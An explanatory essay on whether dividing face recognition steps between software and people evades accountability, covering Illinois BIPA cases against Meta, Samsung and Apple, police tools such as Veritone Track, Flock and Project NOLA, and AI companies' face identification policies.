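# Does splitting a restricted AI capability between software and people avoid accountability?

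## How a restricted capability can be divided between software and people

A restricted capability is a result that some rules forbid an AI system to produce, or allow only on certain conditions. A typical example is naming a stranger from a photograph of their face. In a split system, software and people each perform some of the steps toward the restricted result, which is produced only at the completing step. When a person performs that step, the company behind the software can argue that its product never did what the rule forbids. Judges, regulators and AI companies then have to decide whether that argument is sound.

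The split system that most people have used is a photo app. In iOS 15, the 2021 iPhone software, Apple's Photos app found the faces and upper bodies in every picture in a user's library, converted each one into a list of numbers, and grouped the lists that closely matched, according to Apple. It typically did this overnight while the phone charged. A large group probably showed one person, but the app had no name for them until the user supplied one. A user who recognised her aunt could type a name, and searching for that name would then bring up the aunt's pictures. Google Photos similarly groups photos that are likely to show the same person and lets the user add a name or nickname, according to Google's *Face Groups retention policy*.

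The app and the user each did part of the job. The app grouped two hundred pictures of the same woman, which might have taken the user an afternoon. The user supplied the one-word name, which the app had no way to find, and only had to do so once. Apple's software matches each new face against the existing groups, so it can add next week's picture of the aunt to the named group without anyone typing anything.

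### The steps of face recognition

A modern face recognition system works in four stages (Rijo 2026, *Explaining facial recognition*). Detection finds a face in an image. Alignment rotates and scales the face so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. A neural network then converts the face into a list of numbers called a template. FaceNet, which Google published in 2015, produces 128 numbers for each face, and the distance between two templates measures how alike the faces are. Finally, the system compares templates and counts a match when the similarity score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the system miss more true ones.

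Face recognition software can compare faces in two ways. Verification checks one face against one claimed identity, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. Identification searches a collection of templates for people the face might belong to, and each identity in the collection adds another chance of a false match. Rules about naming strangers mostly target identification.

A match shows only that two templates are alike. Someone or something still has to attach a name to one of them. In a police database, the stored record already includes a name, so the name is available as soon as there is a match, but in a photo app the groups start out unnamed. Attaching a name is therefore best treated as a fifth step. Either software or a person can perform any of the five steps, though not equally well.

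| Step | Software | A person |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Finds the region that contains a face | Draws a box around the face |
| Alignment | Rotates and scales the region | Marks the eyes, nose and mouth by hand |
| Template | Computes a string of numbers | Measures the positions of features, slowly and crudely |
| Comparison | Scores the similarity of templates against a threshold | Looks at two photographs, or at a shortlist |
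| Attaching a name | Copies the name from a stored record | Types the name of someone they recognise |

In the 1960s, as Rijo recounts, Woody Bledsoe and two colleagues built a system in which people did the early steps, marking the positions of the eyes, ears and nose in photographs by hand. A computer then looked for a stored image that fitted those positions. This reverses the photo app's division of work, since people prepared the faces and the machine matched them. The designer chooses where the human step goes, because the technology doesn't determine it.

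Scale limits how the work can be divided, however. A person can compare a face with ten others but not with ten million. If software narrows ten million candidates to ten and a person picks one of them, the person completes the identification, but the software has ruled out 9,999,990 candidates. Asking who performed the last step is therefore a poor way to determine who did the work.

### Three questions inside "evading accountability"

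Complaints that a split system evades accountability can differ. Some are about whether a rule's wording covers a given step or the system as a whole. For example, a rule against identifying people by their faces may not cover software that only groups similar faces, but a rule against making face templates without consent covers the same software whether or not anyone types a name.

Even if the rule covers the whole sequence, someone still has to answer for it. Apple wrote the grouping software, the user's phone ran it and the user typed the name, so Apple and the user can each point to a step that the other took. Attribution means treating one party as responsible for steps that another performed. Even the basic facts it depends on can be hard to establish. Law360 reported in *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit* that a suit by Samsung phone and tablet users failed on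 appeal in August 2026 because they had not plausibly alleged that Samsung has their data.

It can also be hard to see that the parts belong together. If one firm groups faces and another holds the names, an auditor who inspects only one of them may find nothing wrong. AI companies face a similar difficulty when users spread a harmful task over many innocent-looking requests, which researchers have studied in experiments. Some legal doctrines allow aggregation, which means judging several acts as one even though each alone would be lawful, but a court can do this only if someone has connected the acts.

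The remedy depends on why an arrangement escapes accountability. If the rule does not cover the arrangement, it is lawful, however bad it looks, and the rule needs better wording. If the rule covers the arrangement but nobody can detect it, new wording will not help, and the regulator needs records or monitoring. Even with a clear rule and full records, a regulator can still lose if the law gives no ground for holding one party responsible for another's steps.

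### Why there is a person in the system

A company may include a human step for reasons other than avoiding accountability, and the law often requires one. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people extra protection against decisions based solely on automated processing, including what *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* (Tech Policy Press) describes as a right to obtain human intervention. A company that adds a human reviewer to such a system may be complying with the law. A human step can also be practical, since only the user knows which face is her aunt's, and a company that leaves the naming to her has less reason to learn whose face it is.

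The same design can also serve as a legal defence. Apple now faces a class action over the face groups in Photos. *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) reports the company's response that it does not know who appears in a user's albums, whether any album has a label, or what the labels say. Not knowing this protects users' privacy, and it also gives Apple a useful argument in court. A company can want both, and the design alone is not enough to tell which it wanted more. What the person in the system can actually do is better evidence.

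Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, supply a helpful distinction here. Most writing about "humans in the loop" asks whether a person takes part in a decision. They ask in addition whether a person *appears* to take part, and the two answers give four kinds of system:

- **Manifest humanity:** a person takes part and everyone can see it, as when a doctor uses imaging software to help with a diagnosis.
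- **Full automation:** no person takes part and none appears to.
- **Skeuomorphic humanity:** a person seems to be involved, but the machine or the procedure has full control. (A skeuomorph is a design feature kept for show, like the shutter click of a phone camera.) Their example is a clerk at a motor vehicle office who delivers the refusal but has no authority to change it.
- **Faux automation:** the system looks automatic, but people do the work out of sight. The expense-report app Expensify used hired workers to transcribe receipts that customers thought its software was reading.

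Either mismatch can mislead someone who has to apply a rule. A company can claim that a human decided even if the clerk involved had no power to change the outcome. Under EU guidance on automated decisions and the GDPR, quoted by Brennan-Marquez and colleagues, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision, and a "token gesture" is not enough. When the workers are hidden, a customer who receives a name within minutes may assume that software found it, although a person completed the identification and a rule about automated systems may not apply.

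The four boxes are simpler than real systems, as the three authors acknowledge. People may know that a human is involved and still be wrong about what the human does. The definition also covers influence over the outcome of particular cases and deliberately leaves out the people who design or train a system. This leaves a gap for split systems. The user who types her aunt's name is a real participant, since she has the information and the time, and can type whatever she likes. But the software computed a template of the aunt's face before the user did anything, and the aunt may never have heard of the app. If a rule restricts the template, the user's freedom to choose the label is irrelevant.

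### The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act

Illinois has such a rule in its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA). The act has become the main source of American court decisions on face recognition by private companies, largely because it lets individuals sue. *Regulating Facial Processing Technologies* (Yew and Xiang, 2022) describes it as the only biometric privacy law in the United States that allowed private suits over the processing of biometric data without consent. Some companies avoid the act by limiting what they offer in Illinois. Google's Nest cameras do not offer familiar-face detection there, and Sony does not sell its Aibo robot dog in the state.

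The Act protects two kinds of data. A *biometric identifier* is a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. *Biometric information* is any information "based on an individual's biometric identifier used to identify an individual". Neither definition covers photographs. A company may therefore hold a photograph of someone's face freely, but may come under the Act once it computes a face template from it, because courts have treated such templates as scans of face geometry.

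Two of the Act's duties matter most for split systems. Section 15(a) applies to any private entity *in possession* of biometric data, which must publish a written policy on how long it will keep the data and when it will destroy them. Under Section 15(b), before an entity *collects, captures, purchases* or otherwise obtains the data, it must tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing them, for what purpose and for how long, and it must receive a written release. (Other provisions restrict profiting from the data and disclosing them.) Neither duty mentions names. Yew and Xiang describe BIPA as regulating information regardless of how anyone uses it. Whether the user ever labels the aunt's pictures might therefore matter much less than the photo app's design suggests, although companies dispute this and the phrase "used to identify an individual" gives them some basis for doing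 so.

Under Section 20, a person whose rights a company has violated can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual loss if that is larger. For years it was unclear what counted as one violation. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held in *Cothron v. White Castle* that a new claim arises with every scan, so an employer whose staff clock in by fingerprint could owe damages for each one. Reginald Clay, a truck driver who sued the Union Pacific railroad, alleged about 1,500 scans. At $5,000 each, his claim alone could have reached $7.5 million, Duane Morris notes in *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*.

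The Illinois legislature changed this with an amendment that took effect on August 2, 2024. A private entity that obtains the same biometric data from the same person by the same method more than once now commits a single violation, and the person is entitled to "at most, one recovery". The same limit applies to repeated disclosure to the same recipient. If a photo app collects a thousand pictures of one face, that should therefore lead to only one award against the company.

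The amendment did not say whether it applied to lawsuits already under way. Three federal trial judges decided that it did not, one of them after first ruling the other way. Several state courts agreed with them, according to Mondaq's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*. On April 1, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, reversed all three judges in *Clay v. Union Pacific*. Charfoos, Reed and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *7th Circuit Confirms BIPA Amendment Has Retroactive Application*. Illinois law applies a change to pending cases if it is procedural, and a change that affects only remedies counts as procedural. The legislature had rewritten section 20, on damages, but not section 15, on what companies must do. So the limit of one recovery per person covers suits that were pending when the amendment took effect.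 Because BIPA is a state law, the Illinois Supreme Court is still free to read it differently.

The amendment reduces what a company can owe for a violation, but it does not make any violation lawful. It also does not clearly help companies that divide the work among themselves. The limit applies to "a private entity" that obtains the same data repeatedly, so two companies that each obtain a template of the same face would seem to owe one recovery each. *Clay* did not settle this, since the appeal was only about pending cases.

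Even one recovery per person can make for a large total when the product is on millions of phones. The class in the Apple case may include 6.5 million people in Illinois, and Young puts the possible total at $32.5 billion, assuming $5,000 each. At the rate for negligent violations, it would be $6.5 billion. At the end of July 2026, the Seventh Circuit declined to hear Apple's challenge to the class, so the users can continue to sue as a group. They still have to prove that Apple collected or possessed the face data, rather than each user doing so on their own phone.

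## Finding what the rule forbids: a technique, a kind of data, an act or a result

Because BIPA restricts face data and not naming, the Apple case may not depend on who typed the aunt's name. Other rules apply to different steps, so anyone judging a system split between software and people needs to know which step the rule covers before asking whether the arrangement looks evasive.

A reliable way to find out whether a rule applies is to write down every step, who performs it, and what they pass to whoever performs the next one. The second stage is to underline the rule's triggers, the words that must be true of something before the rule applies to it, and look for a step or series of steps that fits them.

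Track, which the American video analysis company Veritone sells to police, is a good system to practise on. MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025) describes how Track follows a person through video by body size, gender, hair, clothing and accessories instead of by face. The software stores the people it detects as "human-like objects" and returns possible matches for a user to review, according to eeNews Europe.

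| Step | Who performs it | What passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering footage from body cameras, drones, YouTube or residents | Police | Video files |
| Finding the people in each frame | Software | Stored figures |
| Choosing a person of interest | Investigator | One figure, or a description |
| Searching the other videos for similar figures | Software | Possible matches |
| Judging the matches | Investigator | Sightings of one person |
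| Arranging the sightings by time and place | Software | A record of the person's movements |
| Attaching a name | Investigator, from other evidence | A named suspect |

A ban on facial recognition covers none of these rows, but a ban on tracking people by their appearance covers the search and the timeline. A rule about decisions that software makes alone probably covers none of them, since an investigator looks at the matches.

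### Five kinds of trigger

Some rules forbid specific **techniques**. In December 2020 the New Orleans city council banned four: facial recognition, characteristic tracking, predictive policing, and cell-site simulators, which pose as phone masts to intercept calls (The Lens, *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*). An inspector can quickly check a system against a list like this, but a designer may be able to get much the same result by using a technique that isn't on the list and having a person do whatever it can't.

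Other rules name a **kind of data**, as BIPA does with scans of face geometry. Such a rule may not cover software that works from different data, even if a person then connects the output to an individual. Biometric Update's *US police tracking people using AI that identifies non-biometric attributes* calls body size a grey area under laws on "biometric data", because a person's build can change while their irises and fingerprints generally don't.

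Third, a rule can forbid an **act**, in which case its reach depends on its verbs. The New Orleans ordinance forbade city officials to "obtain, retain, possess, access, sell, or use" a banned technology or information derived from it. The long list makes it harder to avoid the rule by having somebody else perform the act, since an officer who never touches the software still obtains information from it. However, the ordinance let the city use evidence from face recognition or characteristic tracking if no city official had generated it, asked for it or known about its creation. An officer who received a tip they hadn't asked for might therefore not break the rule, but one who requested a search would.

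Rules can also depend on the **degree of automation**. The GDPR has a rule on *solely* automated decisions, and adding a person may take a system outside it. By contrast, a draft New Orleans Police Department policy, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, defines facial recognition as an "automated or semi-automated process that assists in identifying an individual", so a system that meets this definition still meets it after a human examiner is added.

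Finally, a rule can forbid a **result**, whatever the means. The 2020 ordinance came close to this in its definition of characteristic tracking, which covered any software "capable of tracking people" by size, clothing, accessories or "any other trait that can be used for tracking purposes". Track clearly fits that definition. Changing the technique does little to help a designer avoid such a rule, but the parties can still dispute who produced the result. Veritone could argue that its software only suggests matches and that the investigator does the tracking. The word "capable" weakens that argument, because the definition depends on what the software can do, not on what it did on a given day.

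Most real rules combine triggers, as San Francisco's face recognition ordinance and the EU's AI Act do, and their reach depends on how the triggers are combined. A rule covers more conduct if it lists six verbs as alternatives instead of one, and less if it sets several conditions that must all be met. If a rule applies only to *biometric data* that a company *collects*, a split system can fall outside it by avoiding either condition, so its designer can pick whichever is easier to avoid.

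### Veritone Track and the bans on face recognition

Track had 400 customers, including state and local police departments and universities, when MIT Technology Review wrote about it in May 2025. Federal prosecutors had begun using it in August 2024. Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, said the vision for Track started from the question of what to offer "if we're not allowed to track people's faces". Another reason, he said, was that Track works when a face is hidden or out of view.

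The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) learned of the product from the magazine and objected to it. Its attorney Nathan Wessler argued that Track does more than speed up what an officer could already do, because no officer could have followed one person through that much video. ACLU policy analyst Jay Stanley called it "potentially authoritarian". Veritone's Jon Gacek answered that Track is a "culling tool" for finding the important parts of videos, not a general surveillance tool.

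Gacek's description fits the table above reasonably well, since the software culls and a person judges. It fits Veritone's marketing less well. In October 2024, a Veritone press release suggested using Track for "near real-time surveillance during public gatherings or protests", though the passage is about spotting suspicious vehicles and patterns rather than faces in a crowd. Steelberg gave a different account of the timing seven months later, telling the magazine that Track ran only on recorded video and was less than a year from handling live feeds.

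Veritone was still selling the tool in May 2026. Its product page, *A better way to track persons and vehicles of interest*, advertises tracking "without using biometric data" as a way to comply with privacy laws. The wording of the bans clearly leaves a gap, but nobody outside the company seems to know how often police use Track to get around them. San Francisco and Oakland have near-complete bans on police face recognition, and Maine and Montana limit it sharply. Veritone has clients in California, but MIT Technology Review could not establish whether any agency had adopted Track in a place with a ban.

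### A rule's purpose and its wording

A restriction on face recognition does not necessarily cover Track just because Track lets police follow people around a city, even if lawmakers passed the restriction to prevent that.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a rule meant to prevent a harm may not be written in terms of that harm. Wessler points out that someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter has the same profile every day, and that following them across many videos is "pretty equivalent to face recognition". He may well be right about the harm, and that is a good reason to amend the law, but a rule written about faces still doesn't cover clothing.

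Courts can properly use a law's purpose to settle doubtful words. A court unsure whether body size counts as "biometric data" can ask what the legislature was worried about, but it may find more than one worry. Wrongful arrests, in which officers trusted a bad match, prompted many of the face recognition laws. If the aim was to prevent mistaken identity, what matters is how often Track confuses two people in similar coats, but a more accurate Track would be worse if the aim was to stop mass tracking.

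Companies can make the same mistake in their own favour. BIPA, a biometric privacy law, has no exception for harmless templates. The maker of a photo app that helps someone find pictures of her aunt would therefore be wrong to assume that the law can't have been meant for it just because the app does nothing like what people fear from face recognition. Steelberg's remark about faces is good evidence that Veritone designed Track with the bans in mind, but designing a product to fall outside a rule does not breach it unless the rule has an anti-circumvention clause or a court reads one in.

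Legislators can anticipate the problem, as the New Orleans city council did. The city had used BriefCam for years to search footage for people and vehicles matching a description, and the software can search thousands of hours of it. The council named BriefCam "and similar software" in its 2020 ban, more than four years before the report on Track.

### Flock's searches for people

Flock's roadside cameras read number plates for police departments across the United States. SlashGear's *Flock Cameras Capture A Whole Lot More Than Your License Plate Number* reports that the company says it does not run facial recognition. But its FreeForm feature lets an officer type a plain description and then searches for footage that fits.

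Police have used FreeForm at least hundreds of times to search for people rather than cars, according to 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*. One search was for a "heavy-set male with a black and white hat" and another for a "person on skateboard". Some searches covered many hundreds of cameras at once, and some mentioned the target's race or signs of their political views. FreeForm users can type any words they like, whereas Veritone says Track does not let users search by skin tone, although its software uses skin tone to tell people apart.

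The officer supplies the description and recognises the person, while the software searches, so Flock's statement about face recognition can be true throughout. But the statement covers only what Flock does, which leaves other companies free to add face recognition. In May 2026 VIDIZMO, a video analysis firm, emailed a deputy police chief in Johnson City, Tennessee, to offer a platform that would search Flock data and body-camera footage together "by face, vehicle, or object in seconds". Bot Mutiny's *VIDIZMO Pitches Facial Recognition on Flock Camera Data* (2026), which relays 404 Media's reporting of the email, adds that according to VIDIZMO's chief executive, the company had not yet run face recognition on Flock footage or built the export tool. If VIDIZMO builds the system, Flock will supply the pictures, VIDIZMO the face search and the police the name, and Flock's statement will still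 be true.

FreeForm remains in use. In August, *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people* (Bonk, 2026) reported on a further tool, which works from driving habits. In September, *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (Corvin, 2026) described 1,200 logs in which police used loitering labels to pull footage of people in cars and on foot. But two bills in Congress would restrict number-plate cameras, and the Los Angeles police let their Flock contract expire over concerns about data ownership, though Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise* reports that the two sides are renegotiating.

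### Searches run by other agencies

Police can also keep the banned technique and change who performs it. The Markup (2021) examined 17 bans on face recognition and found that in six of the cities, officials acknowledged loopholes through which police could still get its results. The bans in Pittsburgh, Boston, Madison, Alameda and two Massachusetts towns did not rule out searches by state or federal agencies or private companies. Some people, including Charlie Baker, then governor of Massachusetts, wanted police to keep access to the technology for emergencies such as the Capitol riot.

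The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* summarises Washington Post reporting that police in San Francisco and Austin asked neighbouring or partner agencies to run searches for them. The officer sends a photograph and gets back a possible name. The department has a decent argument that it complied if the local rule only forbids it to operate the software, but almost none if the rule also covers obtaining information from such software.

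Something similar happened in New Orleans before its 2020 ban on facial recognition. When the ACLU of Louisiana asked the city for records that November, the city replied that its police did not "employ" facial recognition software. Emails released a few weeks later showed detectives sending requests to the state through an established procedure. The city's reply was defensible only if "employ" was read narrowly, and it misled everybody who relied on it. Even the police superintendent said he had not known that the department had access to the software.

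In 2022 the council reversed course and voted 4–2 to let police request face recognition searches in violent crime investigations, Myers reported in The Times-Picayune. The requests went to the Louisiana Fusion Center, a data-sharing operation at state police headquarters, and police had to report to the council every quarter on how many they made and whether arrests followed, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022). Borrowed searches in New Orleans are therefore now lawful, within limits, and should be recorded. Borrowed searches were still going on elsewhere in January 2025, when Fortune (2025) noted that most departments had no duty to report using face recognition and that few kept records of it.

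### The private camera network in New Orleans

The 2022 rules were written for searches that police would request and a government examiner would run. By then Project NOLA, a non-profit founded in 2009 by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, was adding face recognition to its own cameras. It gathers video from more than 5,000 cameras, mostly on private property, and about 200 of them can compare the faces of passers-by with a "hot list" of roughly 250 people, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025). According to ASIS's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*, when the software found a match, it sent a name and location to officers' phones through an app, and the officers went to find the person.

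In this arrangement, a private body does everything up to naming the person, and the police make the arrest. Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in April 2025, shortly before the Washington Post revealed them, because she thought they might break the ordinance. Agaro (2025), writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, considers them a clear violation. According to Biometric Update, Kirkpatrick still supports the technology and asked the council how an alert differs from a 911 call by a citizen who has spotted a wanted man.

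The comparison is partly fair, since police may act on a tip from a stranger and the 2020 ordinance itself allowed for evidence the city had not sought. But a passer-by who recognises a wanted man hasn't compared everyone else on the street with a list. Project NOLA is also not much of a stranger to the police. Lagarde told Michigan Public that he still sends police "unsolicited" tips and can do so because he keeps track of whom they are looking for. An officer who lets a partner know what he wants and then receives it has in effect made a request.

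The department has also relied on the meaning of the word "use". In *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, Stanley (2026) describes emails, obtained by the privacy researcher Matthew Wollenweber, that show officers still sending photographs to Lagarde in November 2025 so that he could locate suspects. When Wollenweber filed a complaint, the department dismissed it on the ground that such requests were not a "use" of facial recognition. Stanley rightly calls this ludicrous as a description of what happened, but it is a weak reading of a rule rather than an absurd one. The department's own draft policy requires officers to log "all requests for and uses of" the technology, including through outside bodies. That wording shows that the department understands why requests need controlling, but it also distinguishes requests from uses. The 2020 ordinance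 left much less room for the argument because it banned *obtaining* derived information.

The rules also may not cover private surveillance, since the ordinance governs the city and constitutional limits on searches mostly govern government. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Michigan Public that the arrangement looks like a "shell game", because surveillance by private individuals may get around those protections. Lagarde replies that his system is more accountable than a public one, because he asks police for a case number with each face recognition request and camera owners can unplug their cameras. Neither safeguard helps a pedestrian who never learns that her face was compared with a list.

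In the autumn of 2025 the council postponed a vote on authorising the live alerts, and it has not passed the proposal. The 2022 rules were still in force in December, when Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended* reported that officers could again watch the cameras remotely but that face alerts remained off. Stanley infers from the emails that face searches for the police have continued since, but concedes that he has no proof. The network is still running, and in August 2026 its website was advertising automatic alarms for the face of any "known shoplifter or blacklisted person", according to Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*.

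### AI companies' rules on identifying faces

The same reading applies to AI companies' rules for their own products. These rules change often, so anyone judging past conduct needs the version in force at the time.

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit building facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them. They also prohibit real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces for law enforcement. The database clause depends on what the customer builds and whether people agreed to it. The law enforcement clause applies only if all its conditions are met, so it doesn't cover a search of last week's footage, which is not in real time, or a shop's security team, which is not the police. A broader clause against compiling or monitoring people's private information without authorisation may cover some of what these two miss, because it applies whether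 or not faces are involved.

Anthropic has approached face recognition by restricting its model's behaviour. In instructions published in 2024, it told Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then its main chat model, to act as though it could not recognise faces. The model was allowed to describe a person in a photograph but not to name them from their features. If the user supplied a name, the model could discuss the named person but not confirm that this was the person in the picture.

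Those instructions leave the user to match the face to a name. The model gives no evidence that the two belong together, so a user who guesses wrong gets facts about somebody else without warning. This is a sensible way to stop a chatbot from recognising strangers, but a user who already has the right name, from a friend or a face search engine, can still ask for everything publicly known about that person. An instruction about recognising faces doesn't affect the answer.

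## Deciding whether the software's output identifies anyone

An AI company can instruct its model not to name a face, but a photo app has no name to withhold until the user types one. BIPA covers the app's processing of the aunt's face only if a face template counts as a "biometric identifier" even when the software that made it can't determine whose face it is. If it does, a company that collects the template needs the aunt's written consent, whether or not the user types a name. Otherwise, the company can keep millions of such templates without having to notify anyone.

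The dispute is over the word "identifier". On the broadest reading, every scan on the Act's list of biometric identifiers counts as one. On a narrower reading, a scan counts only if it could identify someone. In 2020, Apple proposed the narrowest reading, that a scan counts only if the company uses it to identify someone.

### Facebook's Tag Suggestions

Clayton Zellmer never used Facebook, but his friends uploaded photographs of him to it. He sued the company, now Meta, over Tag Suggestions, a feature launched in 2010 that proposed names for the faces in users' photographs. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against him in June 2024. In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Judge Nelson (2024) described the usual four stages of face recognition: the software detected a face, aligned it, converted it into a string of numbers that Facebook called a face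 signature, and compared the signature with stored templates. It then deleted the signature, whether or not it had found a match.

Facebook made the stored templates only for its own users. It searched only the templates of people who were connected to the uploader and had switched face recognition on, which were a small part of the collection.

The trial judge had rejected the consent claim because Facebook could not practically get written releases from strangers. The appeals court disagreed. Section 15(b) protects "a person's or a customer's" data, so it covers people who have never dealt with the company, even when getting their consent is difficult. Many people pictured in photo apps are in this position. Meta still won because the court decided that Zellmer's face signature was not a biometric identifier.

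Nelson started from the ordinary meaning of "identifier", which is "one that identifies". In his view, the statutory list narrows that meaning without replacing it. On this reading, the list leaves out some things that can identify people, such as photographs, but a face scan that can't identify anyone also falls outside the Act, even though face scans are listed. He found support in the other listed items, since fingerprints, voiceprints and iris scans are all unique to a person. He also relied on *Bond v. United States*, in which a woman had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's car door and mailbox. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as using a "chemical weapon", although the statutory definition was broad enough to cover her chemicals.

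Zellmer reasonably replied that the legislature put "used to identify an individual" in the definition of biometric information but not in the definition of biometric identifier, and lawyers normally assume that such a difference is deliberate. Nelson answered that the word "identifier" made the phrase unnecessary. He added that Zellmer's reading would force Meta to abandon key services or risk perpetual liability. This appeal to consequences is hard to reconcile with the earlier part of his opinion, where he corrected the trial judge by insisting that courts must apply clear words even if the consequences are harsh.

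The rest of the case depended on evidence. Gary McCoy, a Facebook product manager, declared that nobody could reverse-engineer a face signature, that the company did not store signatures, and that non-users in photos were anonymous to it. Zellmer argued that a signature could predict a person's age and gender. The court was not persuaded, because knowing a person's gender rules out only about half of the population, and Facebook's software had matched Zellmer, a man, to a woman.

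Reverse engineering matters less than the opinion suggests. Face recognition software compares templates and doesn't need to turn the numbers back into a face. Zellmer's signature couldn't identify him because Facebook had no template of him to compare it with. If the same software had scanned a friend of the uploader who had an account and had enabled the feature, it could have suggested that friend's name. Identification depends on which templates a company has stored, so a scan that identifies nobody at one company may identify someone at another.

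Other companies should therefore be careful with the ruling, though the law firm Mintz, in *String Of Numbers Or Identifier*, called it a plausible path forward for businesses that offer face matching. Facebook kept Zellmer's signature for a tiny fraction of a second, whereas a photo app needs to keep its templates to sort later pictures. Nelson limited his conclusion to the record before him and left open whether making a signature and deleting it almost at once counts as "collecting" it. His court was also interpreting Illinois law, which the Illinois Supreme Court is free to read differently.

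### Unnamed faces in Samsung's Gallery app

Five weeks later, a federal trial judge in Illinois applied the same reasoning to an app that does keep its templates. In *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America Inc*, Samsung asked Judge Jenkins (2024) to dismiss a suit by its phone and tablet users before either side had produced evidence, so she had to take the users' description of the software as true.

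According to that description, the Gallery app comes installed on every device. It scans the geometry of each face in a new picture and groups pictures of similar faces into stacks, much as Apple's Photos app does. Users can't switch this off. The stacks have no names unless the user adds them.

Samsung argued that "users' own knowledge, not the technology, is what may identify people" in their photographs. The users replied that picking one person out of "the sea of faces" in hundreds or thousands of pictures does identify that person. The two sides largely agreed about what the software did but disagreed about what "identify" means.

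Jenkins held, as Samsung had argued, that a listed scan counts only if it can identify an individual, and that identifying an individual means establishing who they are. Software that groups unnamed faces and leaves the naming to the user does not do that. She thought this reading also fitted the Act's purpose, because a face scan is "meaningless if there is no way to determine who it belongs to".

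She also dismissed the case on the separate ground that Samsung neither possessed nor collected the data. In August 2026, the Seventh Circuit upheld a later dismissal on that ground alone. In a footnote to *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America, Incorporated*, Judge Lee (2026) assumed without deciding that the Act covers the templates. Jenkins's ruling on whether unnamed stacks identify anyone is therefore still one trial judge's opinion.

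Samsung's argument works best for the first picture. Once a user has labelled a stack with her aunt's name, the software can file later pictures of the aunt there, using a name the user supplied only once. After many such pictures, it is hard to maintain that the technology plays no part in identifying the aunt.

The users did not base their case on this. They argued that it did not matter if the app could not identify anyone, even in combination with other information on the device. A court would find it harder to decide a claim that the app files new pictures under a typed name. Samsung could still argue in its defence that the name and the template are stored together only on the user's phone, but that defence concerns who holds the data.

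### Judges who count every face scan

Other judges in the same federal district had already reached the opposite conclusion. As Jenkins recorded, the court in *Konow v. Brink's* found in March 2024 that the Act's "plain language" did not require an identifier to identify a unique person. The court in *Brown v. AS Beauty* rejected the same defence in May. On this reading, the Gallery app makes a biometric identifier whenever it scans the geometry of a face, even if the user never types a name.

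*Hazlitt v. Apple* belongs somewhere in the middle, though it often appears on the same side. In this lawsuit over the Photos app, Apple argued that its face templates were anonymous, that users typed in any names themselves, and that Apple never received them. In November 2020, at an early stage of the case, Judge Rosenstengel called Apple's reading of "identifier" too narrow. She wrote that the word signals that the listed types of data "could be used to identify a person". Her second reason was that, even if Apple was right about the law, the users had alleged that the app runs an algorithm to identify the owner of the device.

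An appeals court later vacated the judgment on other grounds, but both sides still use the opinion. Nelson cited it to support his view that the Act applies if a company *could* identify someone from a scan, whether or not it does. Jenkins first contrasted it with *Zellmer*, then distinguished it because of the alleged algorithm. Neither Nelson nor Jenkins has been receptive to Apple's narrowest reading, since both consider what the scan is capable of.

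In *Martell v. X Corp.*, from June 2024, the social network X had checked uploaded images for nudity and related content using PhotoDNA, software that gives each image a code called a hash. According to Inside Privacy, a privacy law blog, the court dismissed the claim partly because the complaint did not show that the hashes could identify the people pictured. The court also raised a practical argument for requiring identification, asking how a business could notify people and get their consent if its scan can't identify them.

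That is a fair question about a stranger in the background of a holiday photo, but it has less force for a customer at a shop counter, who can read a notice and sign a form before the shop knows anything about her. Four days after *Martell*, the court in *Zellmer* rejected the idea that strangers fall outside the Act because they are hard to reach. The *Martell* court did not need the argument, because it had also found no good reason to think that PhotoDNA scanned the geometry of faces. That finding alone would have ended the case even under the broadest reading.

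### When the company already has the name

Two rulings in *Daichendt v. CVS Pharmacy* show that whether a face scan identifies someone may depend more on the company's other data than on the scan itself. Customers sued CVS for scanning their faces. In December 2022 the court dismissed their complaint because they had not alleged that CVS had any information, such as names or addresses, that could connect the scans to their identities. The customers then added that they had entered their names, email addresses and phone numbers at a computer terminal in the shop before the scan, and in May 2023 the court let the claim go ahead.

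Both complaints described the same kind of scan, and in both a person supplied the name while the machine supplied the scan. But CVS's customers typed their names into CVS's own terminal, whereas nothing in the Samsung complaint suggested that users' labels ever reached Samsung. Jenkins used the comparison to explain why Samsung should win, but it also shows the limits of Samsung's argument. Under this test, a company that can match the name to the scan afterwards gains nothing from having a human do the naming.

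The same question has now come up in Apple's case. In September 2025, Apple asked for judgment on the ground that the People album, where Photos puts its groups of faces, does not "know" anyone's actual identity, as MLex's *Apple says BIPA does not apply to People album feature* (2025) reports. Rosenstengel, who still has the case, considered more than the album. In her class certification order of June 2026, quoted in Beecher Local's *Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans* (2026), she accepted that the templates contain no names. But Apple knows its users' names and email addresses from their Apple IDs, so she left open whether Apple could identify them from their templates, "alone or in combination" with that information.

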